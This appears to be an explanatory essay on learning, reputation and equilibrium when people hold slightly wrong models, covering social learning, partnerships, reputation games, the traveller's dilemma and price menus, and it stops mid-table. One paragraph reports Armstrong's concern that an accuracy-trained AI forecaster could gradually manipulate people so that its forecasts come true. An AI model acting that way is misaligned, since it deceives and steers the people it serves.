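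Suppose n people in a row have made the same choice. The model implies that the chance of the next person breaking the run is roughly proportional to

- n^(−α/α̂) if the run is wrong,
- n^(−(α+1)/α̂) if the run is right.

Somebody is certain to break the run eventually if these chances add up to infinity as n grows, which happens when the power of n is −1 or higher. Otherwise, the run may last forever.

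Suppose α is 2 but people think it is 2.1, so they slightly underrate others' information. The power is then about −0.95 for wrong runs and −1.43 for correct ones. Wrong runs always end, correct runs can last, and eventually everyone chooses correctly. If people think α is 1.9, the power for wrong runs is about −1.05, so a wrong run may last forever. If they think it is 3.1, the power for correct runs is about −0.97, so even correct runs always end and people never settle on either choice.

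Slightly underrating others even has an advantage over having a correct model. Arieli and colleagues show that the expected number of people who choose wrongly is finite when people slightly underrate others, but infinite when they have a correct model and α is 2. People who trust others a little less reveal more of their own information, which helps those who come later, though each of them would do better by weighing the evidence correctly.

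### Partners who misread each other

Learning can fail even when new information keeps arriving. Murooka and Yamamoto give an example in which two partners see the results of their joint work every period. The results are always informative, but a tiny error still stops the partners from learning the truth.

Call the partners Helen and Mark. In each period they choose how much to shirk, x₁ and x₂, and then see the output

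y = a − θ(x₁ + x₂) + ε,

where a is the team's capability, θ is the damage that shirking does, and ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Neither can see how much the other shirks. The true θ is 0.8, but they know only that it is between 0.7 and 0.9, and at first they consider every value in that range equally likely. A partner who shirks by x gets

y + x − x²/2,

so the best choice is x = 1 − θ, or 0.2 if θ is 0.8. Someone who thinks shirking does less damage shirks more.

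Helen knows a, but Mark thinks it is 0.03 higher, so he overrates the team. Each also assumes that the other shares their view, a common mistake that psychologists call the *false-consensus effect*.

There is a steady state in which both are roughly right. If their beliefs about θ are θ₁ and θ₂, each expects the other to shirk as much as they do themselves, so their beliefs match the average output when

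a − 2θ₁(1 − θ₁) = a + 0.03 − 2θ₂(1 − θ₂) = a − 0.8(2 − θ₁ − θ₂).

The solution near the truth is θ₁ ≈ 0.862 and θ₂ ≈ 0.840. If Mark's error were only 0.003, the solution would be θ₁ ≈ 0.805 and θ₂ ≈ 0.803. The steady state therefore approaches the truth as his error shrinks to zero, unlike the steady states in the sweetener example.

However, Helen and Mark's beliefs converge to it with probability zero, because any difference between their beliefs tends to grow. To see why, suppose first that Mark makes no error and that their beliefs differ slightly.

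| | Helen | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about θ | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Own shirking | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Total shirking they assume | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Output actually lost, on average | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Value of θ that would explain the loss | 0.762 | 0.842 |

Helen assumes that Mark shirks as much as she does. Since he works harder than that, output is better than she expects, and she concludes that shirking does even less damage than she thought. Mark makes the opposite mistake and concludes that it does more. Their beliefs about the damage differ by 0.02, but the values they infer from the new results differ by 0.08. As they act on these results, they misjudge each other's effort more and more.

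If both had the same view of the team's capability, this could never start. They would begin with the same belief, see the same output and draw the same conclusion every time, so each would be right about what the other was doing. Both would then learn that θ is 0.8.

Because of Mark's error, he and Helen respond differently to chance events, so their beliefs wouldn't stay at the steady state even if they reached it. There, Helen would assume total shirking of about 0.28 and Mark about 0.32. If output fell by 0.1 by chance, the value of θ needed to explain that period's result would rise by about 0.36 for Helen and 0.31 for Mark. Their beliefs can return to the steady state only along one narrow path, and these unequal responses keep pushing them off it.

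Once the two partners' beliefs are off the path, they move apart quickly. The equations that Murooka and Yamamoto use for late periods imply that, near the truth and when Mark's error is very small, the gap grows with the cube of time, so doubling the number of periods multiplies it by about eight. With probability 1, one partner ends up certain that θ is 0.7 and the other that it is 0.9.

Mark's error hardly changes what each partner would do with a given belief about θ. But small differences in the partners' conclusions affect later results, and over time their beliefs about θ become very different.

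### How seriously should one take the extremes?

Murooka and Yamamoto don't claim that partners would stay at the extremes forever. A partner who believed θ was 0.7 would shirk by 0.3 and expect the pair to lose 0.42 of output. One who believed it was 0.9 would shirk by 0.1 and expect to lose 0.18. They would actually lose 0.32 on average, so, ignoring Mark's small error about capability, their surprises would average 0.10 and 0.14 a period. A few hundred periods would be enough to distinguish these surprises from noise, and the partners might then start to doubt their models. Because the surprises would persist, the extremes are not a self-confirming equilibrium. The firmer conclusion is that beliefs can't settle near the truth.

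The damage to the partnership is also small in this example. Total shirking is 0.4 at the extremes, the same as when both partners know the truth, so output doesn't change. The main effect is on how the partners split the payoff. The one who shirks more gains 0.075 and the other loses 0.085, so their combined payoff falls by only 0.01.

Mark's overconfidence alone would not cause the failure. In a companion paper from 2023, Murooka and Yamamoto prove that if each partner's view of the team's capability is common knowledge and the errors are small, both partners end up with nearly correct beliefs with probability 1. Mark would still overrate the team, but Helen would know it and could predict his effort. Failure requires only a slight tendency to think the other person's view is closer to one's own than it is.

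If Helen knows exactly how Mark is mistaken, she learns the true θ, but Mark's beliefs still can't settle at the nearly correct value. Learning can also fail when both partners know the team's capability but don't realise that they started with different beliefs about θ. Their beliefs then end up at the extremes with positive probability, though they may learn the truth instead.

Whether disagreements grow depends on how strongly beliefs affect the outcome through people's actions. Suppose both partners raise their estimate of θ by a small amount d. If their actions stayed the same, they would expect output to fall by 0.4d, because total shirking is 0.4. But each also shirks less by d, which raises expected output by 1.6d. The second effect is opposite to the first and four times as large. Murooka and Yamamoto prove that, under some technical conditions, small errors prevent people from learning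 something close to the truth whenever this ratio is above 1. The ratio is 3 in a contest between two rivals that they also analyse. For two firms that choose how much to produce and learn about demand from the market price, it is above 1 only if the cost of producing an extra unit falls as output rises, so the theorem does not apply when that cost is constant or rising.

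## Can a slightly wrong reading of signals destroy a reputation?

A small error about other people's tastes can ruin what a population learns about a product, but a small error in how customers read a firm's results appears to do little harm to the firm's reputation. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, claims that in his model such an error, however small, wipes out everything a patient firm gains from its reputation. That claim appears to be wrong, because a calculation with the paper's own methods shows that a small error lowers the firm's payoff very little.

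Vong's example is a game from *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003). A firm meets a new customer in every period. The firm chooses high or low effort while the customer chooses between an expensive product and a cheap one. The table gives the firm's payoff first.

| | Customer buys expensive | Customer buys cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
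| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort always earns the firm 1 more than high effort, so in a single sale the firm chooses low effort, the customer buys the cheap product, and each gets 1. A customer prefers the expensive product only if she thinks high effort is more likely than not. If the firm could publicly commit to high effort, she would buy the expensive product and the firm would earn 2.

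### A small chance of commitment

Economists began to study reputation in this way in 1982, to explain why a chain store might fight its first few competitors at a loss to frighten off the rest. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved more generally that if there is any chance that a long-lived player is committed to the action it would most like to commit to, a patient player who isn't committed earns almost as much as if it were.

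Suppose customers can see the firm's past effort and think there is a 1% chance that the firm is *committed*, meaning it always makes high effort. Otherwise it is *ordinary* and does whatever pays best. An ordinary firm can imitate a committed one, and *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a short proof that this works.

By Bayes' rule, each time customers see high effort, they divide the probability that the firm is committed by the probability they had given to high effort. A customer buys cheap only if she gives high effort a probability of one half or less, so each time a customer buys cheap and the firm makes high effort, the probability that it is committed at least doubles. Starting from 1%, six doublings bring that probability to 64%, and a seventh would take it above 100%. An imitating firm therefore meets at most six customers who buy cheap, and it earns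 2 from everyone else.

With a discount factor of δ, the firm's average payoff is at least 2δ⁶, or 1.88 if δ is 0.99. An ordinary firm must earn at least this much in every Nash equilibrium because it could imitate the committed firm, even if it doesn't. Customers only have to expect high effort, and needn't ever become convinced that the firm is committed.

This small change in beliefs already has a large effect. If customers were certain that the firm was ordinary, low effort forever would be an equilibrium with a payoff of 1, however patient the firm was. A 1% doubt eliminates that equilibrium. For a fixed δ, the guarantee vanishes as the doubt shrinks to zero, but slowly. With a doubt of one in a million, at most 19 customers buy the cheap product, and a firm with a δ of 0.99 still gets at least 1.65.

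### When customers see only results

Now suppose customers see only whether each product turned out well. High effort gives a good signal with probability p and low effort with a smaller probability q.

If customers know the firm is ordinary, noise limits what it can earn. Let V be its highest possible equilibrium payoff. To make effort worthwhile, the firm's future payoff has to be lower after a bad signal than after a good one, by some amount d. Low effort gains 1 today, so d must satisfy

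δ(p − q)d ≥ 1 − δ.

But a firm that makes high effort still gets bad signals with probability 1 − p, and customers punish it for them. Its future payoff can't exceed V even after a good signal, so if the customer buys expensive,

V ≤ 2(1 − δ) + δ(V − (1 − p)d).

Combining the two inequalities gives

V ≤ 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q).

The firm can always get 1 from low effort, so the upper limit is the larger of 1 and the formula's value. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.3, the limit is 1.25. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, the formula gives 0.67, so the limit is 1.

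Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, extended their theorem to noisy signals. In this game, any positive probability of commitment guarantees a patient ordinary firm a payoff of nearly 2 in every equilibrium. Compared with the most it could earn if customers knew it was ordinary, the firm gains 0.75 when p is 0.7 and 1 when p is 0.6. If customers thought the firm might be committed to making high effort just over half the time, they would still buy expensive, and a patient firm would earn almost 2.5.

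These gains don't last forever. Cripps and colleagues proved that for any fixed discount factor, customers eventually learn that an ordinary firm is ordinary. Once they are nearly convinced that it is committed, a single bad signal hardly changes their minds, so the firm does best to cut its effort now and then. Over time, customers can detect these cuts from the firm's record. The earlier theorem still holds because it concerns the firm's discounted payoff from the start of the game. For any given discount factor, the firm gets nearly all of that payoff before some date, and its reputation can collapse later.

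### Vong's claim

In Vong's version, customers are right about the ordinary firm's signals but slightly overestimate how often a committed firm would produce good ones. They put the probability at p + ε, perhaps because they imagine that a committed firm also has exceptional quality control.

With p = 0.7, q = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, an ordinary firm can produce any long-run frequency of good signals from 30% to 70% by varying how often it exerts high effort. Customers expect 71% from a committed firm, which no behaviour can produce. Even if the firm always exerts high effort, the best explanation of its record is an ordinary firm that does so. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero for that explanation and 0.00024 for commitment.

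Vong infers that customers won't credit good results to commitment, so a patient firm can earn no more than it would if customers knew it was ordinary. Its payoff would then fall from nearly 2 to at most 1.25, or to 1 if p is 0.6. By his theorem, this happens however small ε is.

The order of limits matters. Vong fixes ε, lets the firm become as patient as necessary, and then shrinks ε to zero. He argues that reputation theorems are about very patient firms, so one should first work out what happens to such a firm in each slightly wrong model. If ε went to zero first, customers would have the correct model again.

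Even if the theorem were true, it wouldn't show that a given firm suffers from a given tiny error. If a committed firm gets 71% good signals and an ordinary one gets 70%, it takes about 9,500 sales for the evidence to shift the odds between them by a factor of ten. If the error were a tenth of a percentage point, it would take nearly a million. A firm with a discount factor of 0.99 gets over 99.9% of its discounted payoff from its first 1,000 sales, long before customers could tell the two apart. The theorem would apply only to firms patient enough to care about much later sales, and the smaller the error, the more patient they would have to be.

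### When commitment still fits

Vong also proves a converse. If customers consider some commitment explanation that the firm can match exactly, its reputation survives even though their model is wrong.

For example, suppose customers underestimate a committed firm and expect 69% good signals. An ordinary firm can produce this frequency by making high effort 97.5% of the time. Customers who expect 69% buy expensive, so a patient firm can get at least

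0.975 × 2 + 0.025 × 3 = 2.025,

which is slightly more than if they had been right.

Overestimates can be harmless too. Suppose the committed firm makes high effort only 55% of the time, and customers think high effort gives a good signal 71% of the time, when the true rate is 70%. They then expect the committed firm to produce good signals 52.55% of the time. An ordinary firm can match this by making high effort about 56.4% of the time, which earns it 2.44, compared with the 2.45 it could have earned if customers had the correct model.

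An exact match is harder with more kinds of signal. In another of Vong's examples, some customers leave no review, and the firm's effort doesn't affect how many reviews are missing. If people think a committed firm would have slightly more missing reviews, no level of effort can match their expectations. Most small errors would be like this, so if Vong's theorem were correct, few reputations would be safe.

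### Why a near match is enough

Vong's proof of the converse also works, with a small loss, when the match is only approximate. It then contradicts his main theorem. Suppose the firm exerts high effort in every period, so 70% of signals are good, but customers expect 71% from a committed firm.

A customer buys cheap only if she expects at most 50% good signals. If she expects exactly 50%, a good signal multiplies the probability of commitment by 0.71/0.50 = 1.42, and a bad one multiplies it by 0.29/0.50 = 0.58. Seven good signals and three bad ones together multiply it by about 2.3, because commitment, which predicts 71% good signals, fits them much better than her expectation does, though not perfectly.

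If she expects 70%, the probability of commitment tends to fall by only about 0.24% every ten periods, and she still buys the expensive product. The logarithm of that probability rises by at least 0.082 on average in each period when the customer buys the cheap product, and falls by at most 0.00024 on average in any other period. Since a probability can't rise above 1, customers can buy the cheap product in at most about 0.3% of periods in the long run.

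A very patient firm can therefore earn at least 1.99 by always making high effort. Every equilibrium must give it at least that much, so 1.25 can't be an upper limit. With p = 0.6 the guarantee is also 1.99, while Vong's limit is 1.

Customers may well conclude, as Vong says, that the firm is ordinary. But the explanation that then best fits the results they see is that the firm is ordinary and works hard, and they are happy to buy the expensive product from such a firm. They would refuse only if they expected much worse results than they see.

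Vong's proof probably has a gap where it uses the upper limit on the payoff of a firm that customers know to be ordinary. That limit depends on a good signal being unable to raise the firm's future payoff above V. The proof treats the firm's current payoff as the same kind of ceiling after every history, but a good signal can often raise the firm's future payoff above its current one. The abstract of a later version of Vong's *The Fragility of Reputation Effects* repeats the claim for any commitment explanation that is even slightly out of reach, and the same objection applies.

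The calculation also covers a firm with a fixed discount factor and customers with a fixed error. If μ is the initial probability of commitment, the discounted share of periods in which customers buy cheap from a firm that always makes high effort is at most

[(1 − δ) log(1/μ) + KL(p ‖ p + ε)] / KL(p ‖ (p + q)/2).

The firm's guaranteed payoff is 2 × (1 − this share) or 1, whichever is higher. The table uses p = 0.7, q = 0.3 and μ = 1%.

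| Discount factor | Guarantee with no error | With an error of 1 point | With an error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 1.89 | 1.88 | 1.73 |
| 0.9999 | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.83 |
| approaching 1 | 2 | 1.99 | 1.84 |

Impatience lowers the guarantee more than a one-point error does. As the error shrinks, each row approaches its no-error figure, and the bottom row approaches 2, so the order of limits doesn't matter for a very patient firm. The loss from a small error is roughly proportional to the square of the error.

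For a very patient firm, the guaranteed payoff stays above 1.25 until the error reaches about 10 percentage points. But once customers expect about 86% good signals from a committed firm, that expectation fits a 70% record no better than an expectation of 50% does. The argument then guarantees only the payoff of 1 that the firm can get from low effort, and it leaves open whether the reputation survives.

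### Customers who overlook changes in behaviour

Customers can also misread a firm in a way that helps it. Jehiel and Samuelson (2011), in *Reputation with Analogical Reasoning*, study customers who see past effort and know how often each type of firm exerts high effort on average. These customers wrongly assume that an ordinary firm behaves the same way in every period, when it actually adjusts its effort to their current beliefs. A patient firm still gets at least the payoff that Fudenberg and Levine's result guarantees, and often more.

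Jehiel and Samuelson work through the same product game with a committed firm that chooses high effort 90% of the time. An ordinary firm that imitated it exactly would earn 2.1. Instead, a patient ordinary firm starts with a run of low effort, which lowers its reputation. When customers are about to switch to the cheap product, the firm chooses high effort just often enough to keep them buying the expensive one.

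Over the whole game the firm makes low effort slightly more than half the time, but every customer buys the expensive product, so the firm earns a little over 2.5. Unlike in the result of Cripps and colleagues, customers may never find out that the firm is ordinary, because they compare its record with two fixed averages and the firm can keep its record between them for as long as the game lasts.

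## Does approximate reasoning prevent these outcomes?

Many of the extreme outcomes described so far depend on people reasoning exactly. Armstrong's donor gives nothing only if the charity refuses to make a prediction that is wrong by £1, and players of Almost Free Lunches end up with £0 only if each will lower her bid to gain a penny. People who reason less exactly often do better, but some kinds of approximation allow a good outcome without making it more likely than a bad one, and others do harm.

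### Tolerating small errors in forecasts

Suppose a forecaster is satisfied with any prediction that is wrong by at most τ. If the response map is a straight line with a slope b between 0 and 1, a prediction P misses its outcome by

|f(P) − P| = (1 − b)|P − P*|,

where P* is the self-confirming prediction. The forecaster therefore accepts every prediction within τ/(1 − b) of P*. For a curved map whose slope never exceeds b in absolute value, all the acceptable predictions still lie within this distance, though some predictions within it may not be acceptable.

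The table applies this to donors who give the prediction a weight of b and then subtract £1. The charity accepts errors of up to £1.

| Weight on the prediction, b | Self-confirming prediction | Acceptable predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £999,998 | £999,996 to £1,000,000 |
| 0.999 | £999,000 | £998,000 to £1,000,000 |
| 0.999999 | £0 | £0 to £1,000,000 |
| 1 | £0 | £0 to £2,000,000 |

The charity's tolerance makes little difference when b is small, because all the acceptable predictions are nearly the same. But they cover a very wide range when b is close to 1, so the charity needs some other reason to choose one.

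Armstrong considers this kind of sloppiness in *Predicting perverse donors* and concludes that it doesn't help. In the last row, the acceptable predictions average £1,000,000, which is what the donor would have given without a prediction. This is a coincidence, because the size of his original cheque still makes no difference.

The acceptable range may exclude the original gift, the figure that would have come true without a forecast. That figure is acceptable only if announcing it changes the outcome by no more than τ. In the table, announcing £1,000,000 changes the gift by exactly £1, so it is only just acceptable. With a tolerance of 99p, it would be unacceptable in every row, and only predictions below £1 would be acceptable in the last row.

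In another of Armstrong's variations, some predictions are slightly less wrong than others. Suppose the donor gives £1 less than any prediction between £100,000 and £200,000, and £2 less than any other. A charity that tolerates an error of up to £1 then has to predict either an amount in that range or an amount no greater than £1, whatever the donor originally meant to give.

Tolerating small errors does help a forecaster who knows what would happen without a forecast and starts from there. If the charity first considers £1,000,000, finds that this forecast would be wrong by only £1 and stops looking, it gets £999,999. But a charity that started at £50,000 would stop there too.

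Small errors can also build up through feedback. Take a donor with b = 0.999 who subtracts nothing, so that £1,000,000 is self-confirming. To be cautious, the charity predicts each year that he will give £10 less than the year before. Its predictions eventually settle at £990,000 and his gifts at £990,010. The charity is never wrong by more than £10, but its caution ends up costing it £9,990 a year.

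If the charity's errors were random, with a typical size of £10 and an average of zero, they would partly cancel out, and gifts would usually stay within a few hundred pounds of £1,000,000. A consistent bias does much more damage than random errors of the same size.

Armstrong worries about a similar build-up in AI forecasters. People react a little even to ordinary forecasts, so an AI that learned which forecasts proved most accurate would gain practice at influencing people. He fears it could move gradually from small influences to serious manipulation. Users who tolerated small errors would have no reason to object along the way, since the forecasts would keep getting more accurate.

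### Ignoring small gains

Players can also ignore small gains. In an *ε-equilibrium*, no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. A player who undercuts a tie in Almost Free Lunches gains at most a penny, so both players naming £1,000,000 is an ε-equilibrium when ε is a penny.

However, every other tie is then also an equilibrium, including the one at £0. These are the same 100,000,001 equilibria that exact players would have if the bonus were only 1p. Unequal bids are not equilibria, because the higher bidder could always gain at least 2p.

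Which tie the players reach depends on where they start. A player who expects the other to name £1,000,000 has no reason to name anything else, and the same is true if she expects £500. Armstrong writes in *Go hungry with Almost Free Lunches* that he would name £1,000,000 or £999,999.99. If both players thought like this, neither would end up more than 3p short of a million pounds. But they would be relying on both finding the same bids obvious, and their tolerance doesn't ensure that.

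Roy Radner's *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980) uses ε-equilibrium to explain how firms in a cartel can cooperate for a limited time. If everyone knows which round is the last, exact reasoning seems to rule out cooperation. The firms have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have nothing to lose by cheating in the one before, and so on back to the start. Radner found that a cartel can still last if the firms are content to get close to their best responses and the industry's life is long compared with the number of firms.

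Suppose two firms each earn 2 a round if they cooperate and 1 if neither does. A firm that cheats a cooperating partner earns 3 that round, after which neither cooperates again. Cheating is most profitable in the last round, when the firm gains 1. Over 100 rounds, that averages only 0.01 a round, so firms that ignore an average gain this small can cooperate to the end. But breaking off cooperation after 37 rounds, or never cooperating at all, is also an equilibrium.

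Tolerance allows even more outcomes in Armstrong's two-option game, where naming n1 always earns a player an extra penny and costs the other £1,000,000. If players ignore gains of a penny, all four outcomes are equilibria, including those in which one player gets a million pounds and the other gets nothing.

### Noisy choices and short chains of reasoning

Instead of ignoring small gains altogether, people may respond to them unreliably. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's *quantal response equilibrium* describes players who usually choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes. As *Social Learning in the Ultimatum Game* explains, these players also believe that other people choose in this way. In the most common version, the odds of choosing action a over action a′ are

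e^(λ(u(a) − u(a′))),

where u is the expected payoff given how the other players actually behave. If λ is zero, players choose completely at random. As λ grows, mistakes become rarer and play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

In *level-k reasoning*, by contrast, players calculate correctly but only for a few steps. A level-0 player chooses without thinking, often at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on.

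Both ideas predict that the size of the bonus matters in the traveller's dilemma. Let R be the bonus for the lower claim and the penalty for the higher one, and suppose claims go up in steps of 1. If a player raises her claim from c to c + 1, her expected payoff changes by

P(other claims more than c) − R × P(other claims c or c + 1).

She earns 1 more if the other player claims more than c. But she gives up the bonus if the other claims exactly c + 1, and incurs the penalty if the other claims exactly c.

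If the other player is sure to claim a particular number, undercutting it by one earns the full R, so it is profitable whenever R is above 1. If the other player's claims are spread over a wide range, raising one's own claim by one step is unlikely to lose R, so a small R hardly matters.

Suppose claims can be anything from 80 to 200 cents. Against a level-0 player who chooses at random, it is worth raising any claim below 200 − 2R. A level-1 player therefore claims about 180 when R is 10 and 100 when R is 50. Each further level lowers the claim by only one cent.

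Quantal response equilibrium gives similar figures. Suppose λ is 0.12, so that each extra cent of expected payoff multiplies the odds of choosing an action by about 1.13. The average claim is then about 175 when R is 10 and about 95 when R is 50, while the Nash equilibrium is 80 in both cases.

Someone who reasons to level 10 in Almost Free Lunches would name about 13p less than £1,000,000. Noisy players with the same λ for each penny would also average about 13p less than the maximum. A small change in the bonus then has only a small effect on the bids, so they no longer collapse abruptly.

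In the two-option game, noise raises payoffs but limited reasoning doesn't. Naming n1 is better whatever the other player does, so even a level-1 player names it. Noisy players with a λ of 0.12 per penny name n2 47% of the time and average about £470,000 each, compared with a penny for exact players. If naming n1 earned an extra £1 instead of a penny, the noisy players would name n2 only about six times in a million. Noise therefore helps only when the extra payoff from naming n1 is small relative to the noise.

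How players come to behave this way also matters. A quantal response equilibrium is a fixed point, but *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory* (Zhuang, Di and Wu, 2014) shows that some of these equilibria are unstable, so players who repeatedly adjust to one another move away from them. In a separate learning model, from *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023), a little extra noise hardly changes claims in the traveller's dilemma when the bonus is modest, but it can overturn the prediction when the bonus is large.

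### What people do in the traveller's dilemma

In 1999, Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt published an experiment in which students played the traveller's dilemma for ten rounds with randomly chosen partners. Claims ranged from 80 to 200 cents, and the penalty varied by group from 5 to 80 cents. Average claims started at about 180 cents and rose when the penalty was 10 cents, but ended up close to the minimum when it was 50.

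Goeree and Holt found the same pattern in 2001 among people who played only once and could claim from 180 to 300 cents. Nearly 80% of them made the lowest possible claim when the penalty was 180 cents, and a similar share made the highest when it was 5 cents.

In *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, Capra, Holt and Lin (2025) had 108 people play a version with claims from 4 to 8 in steps of 0.5. They used only one penalty, so their experiment can't test the effect of changing the penalty, but it provides another average to compare with the theories.

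The 1999 averages in the table are for the last five rounds. Where two claims are equally good replies to a random opponent, the table gives the lower one.

| Year | Range of claims | Penalty | Nash equilibrium | Best reply to a random opponent | Average claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 80–200 | 10 | 80 | 180 | 186 |
| 1999 | 80–200 | 50 | 80 | 100 | close to 80 |
| 2001 | 180–300 | 5 | 180 | 290 | 280 |
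| 2001 | 180–300 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 201 |
| 2025 | 4–8 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5.94 |

When the penalty is small, the reply to a random opponent is much closer to what people do than the Nash equilibrium is, and when the penalty is large it is about as close. The quantal response figures of 175 and 95 are also near the 1999 averages. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because a λ of 0.12 is close to what the experimenters estimated from their own data, but the same λ fits both penalties.

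An average can hide large differences between people. In the 2025 experiment, 26% of participants made the lowest possible claim, although the average was close to 6. *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022) includes an experiment that varied both the penalty and the range of claims and also found that people differ in how far they reason.

Even irrelevant details can change how far people reason. Capra and colleagues also ran a version in which one player claimed first and the other claimed second, without seeing the first claim. The order should make no difference, yet 37% of those who went first made the lowest claim, compared with 15% of those who went second.

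*Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* varied each player's penalty separately. When both penalties rose together, the effect on a player's claims came entirely from the change in their own penalty. This fits level-1 reasoning, in which only a player's own penalty matters. But players with a low penalty claimed less when the other player's penalty rose, so some of them seem to have considered what the other player would do.

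Most experts don't play the equilibrium either. *Iterated Regret Minimization* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) describes a contest in which members of the Game Theory Society submitted strategies for Basu's original game. Of the 45 who submitted a single number, 38 chose 90 or more and only three chose 2. Matched against all the entries, a claim of 97 did best, averaging $85.09, and a claim of 2 did worst, averaging $3.92.

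Evidence from language models is much weaker. Roberts, Moore and Fisher (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?*, found that two small models were indifferent between claims of 99 and 100 when the penalty was 2, and leaned towards 99 when it was 20. This resembles the human pattern, but the researchers compared only those two claims, so they couldn't tell how low the models would go. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 studies, found consistent differences between language models and people in strategic games, which is a reason not to use the models as substitutes for human players.

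### Minimising regret

Halpern and Pass propose a criterion for players who can't predict each other. A player's *regret* is the difference between what she gets and the most she could have got, given what the other player did. She finds the largest regret each claim could cause and keeps only the claims for which it is smallest. She then assumes that the other player has done the same and repeats the process with the remaining claims.

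In Basu's game with a bonus of 2, every claim from 96 to 100 has a maximum regret of 3. For example, someone who claims 100 when the other player claims 90 gets 88, but would have got 91 by claiming 89. Any claim below 96 has a regret of at least 4 if the other player claims 100. In the next round, both players consider only 96 to 100. The maximum regret is now 2 for a claim of 97 and still 3 for the others, so both players claim 97, the number that did best in the experts' contest.

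For a larger bonus p, up to 49, the same process gives

100 − 2p + 1,

so a bonus of 20 leads to a claim of 61. Halpern and Pass say that the claim falls to 2 once p reaches 50. In fact, a claim of 3 has a slightly lower maximum regret until p is about 97, but the general pattern is right. As with level-1 reasoning, a small change in the bonus produces only a small change in the claim. In Almost Free Lunches, both players would name £999,999.97.

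Halpern and Pass acknowledge that the method is odd in one respect, since a player who knew that the other would claim 97 should claim 96. They answer that a player who minimises regret assumes almost nothing about the other player. She thinks it very unlikely that the other also minimises regret, and uses that possibility only to choose between otherwise equally good claims.

Minimising regret doesn't help in the two-option game, because a player who names n1 never regrets it. In other games it can turn a small difference in payoffs into a large loss. Halpern and Pass give an example in which two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. If both choose B, each gets 1, and if both choose A, player 1 gets 1.01 and player 2 gets 0.99.

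Player 1's largest possible regret is 1 if he chooses A and 1.01 if he chooses B, so he chooses A. Player 2's is 1 if she chooses A and 0.99 if she chooses B, so she chooses B. They both get nothing, although each would have received about 1 if they had chosen the same option. If player 2's payoff from A had also been 1.01, both would have chosen A. Lowering that one payoff by 0.02 therefore reduces what each player gets from 1.01 to 0, even though both choosing A is a strict equilibrium before and after the change.

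### When approximation makes things worse

Noise pushes players towards actions that are safe when others make mistakes. In the traveller's dilemma with a small penalty, these actions are high claims, but in other games the safe actions can be bad for everyone.

In the minimum-effort game, for instance, two companies depend on whichever of them makes less effort. Suppose each unit of effort costs 0.99 and the most a company can do is 100 units. If both do 100, each earns 1, and this is an equilibrium for exact players. Now suppose each company thinks there is a 2% chance that the other will do nothing by mistake. Even if the other would otherwise do 100, a company that makes an effort of i expects to earn

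0.98i − 0.99i,

which is a loss for any i above zero. Both companies therefore do nothing. A small chance of error has destroyed the good equilibrium, although in Almost Free Lunches noise keeps bids close to the maximum.

An opponent who reasons exactly can also exploit a player who follows a predictable rule. In Basu's game, regret minimisation is therefore safe against such opponents only if the bonus is small. With a bonus of $2, a regret minimiser claims $97, and an opponent who expects this can claim $96. He then gets $98 and she gets $94, so she loses little. With a bonus of $20, she claims $61 and he can claim $60, which earns him $80 and leaves her with $40.

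Repeated play makes it harder for one tolerant player to protect the outcome. Suppose Lucy ignores gains of a penny in Almost Free Lunches but Pete does not, and they start at £1,000,000 and take turns to change their bids. Pete goes down to £999,999.99. Lucy could now gain 3p by undercutting him, which is too much for her to ignore. Matching him gets her within a penny of that gain, so she matches him, and Pete undercuts her again. Lucy's tolerance only halves the speed at which their bids fall, from 2p every two moves to a penny.

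If Lucy ignored gains of up to 3p, she would keep her bid at £1,000,000 after Pete's first move. The undercutting would end there, just as it would if she had committed to that bid.

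## Does doubting one's own model help?

Someone who reasons exactly can still allow for the chance that their model is wrong. For a seller with a slightly wrong model of her customers, allowing for this prevents a large loss. In other cases, doubt keeps people in a self-confirming equilibrium that more confident people would leave.

### A seller and her price list

Suppose a shop sells a basic coat and a premium one, both of which cost nothing to make. The seller thinks half her customers want only a basic coat and would pay £10 for it, while the other half would pay £10 for a basic coat or £30 for a premium one. If customers who are indifferent between the two coats choose the premium one, her best prices are £10 and £30, and she expects to earn £20 per customer.

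In fact, the second group would pay only £29.99 for the premium coat. At £30 it isn't worth buying, so they all buy the basic coat, and misjudging that one valuation by a penny halves her profit to £10 per customer.

The menu that is best under the seller's model usually contains ties like this, because the seller raises each price until some customers are about to switch to something else. *Sellers with misspecified models* (Madarász and Prat, 2017) shows that if those customers might switch to a very different item, even a slight error about preferences can cause a large loss, and the loss need not shrink as the error does.

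An example in *Screening with an Approximate Type Space* (Madarász and Prat, 2010), an earlier draft, shows that more market research may not help either. Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a generic product is worth £10 to everyone. Half the customers want nothing better, and each of the others has an ideal customised version, worth between £10 and £50 to them. A seller who knew everyone's tastes could earn £20 per customer. Suppose instead that the seller studies a limited number of typical customers, makes a version for each and charges exactly what it is worth to them. Anyone whose taste falls between those of two typical customers finds every customised version slightly overpriced and buys the generic product. Nearly everyone falls between, so she earns £10 per customer however many typical customers she studies.

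In Madarász and Prat's remedy, the seller works out the best menu for her model, then discounts each item by a fixed fraction τ of the profit on it. More profitable items therefore get larger discounts. The table shows this remedy applied to the coats with a τ of 2.6%.

| Pricing | Basic coat | Premium coat | Second group buys | Profit per customer |
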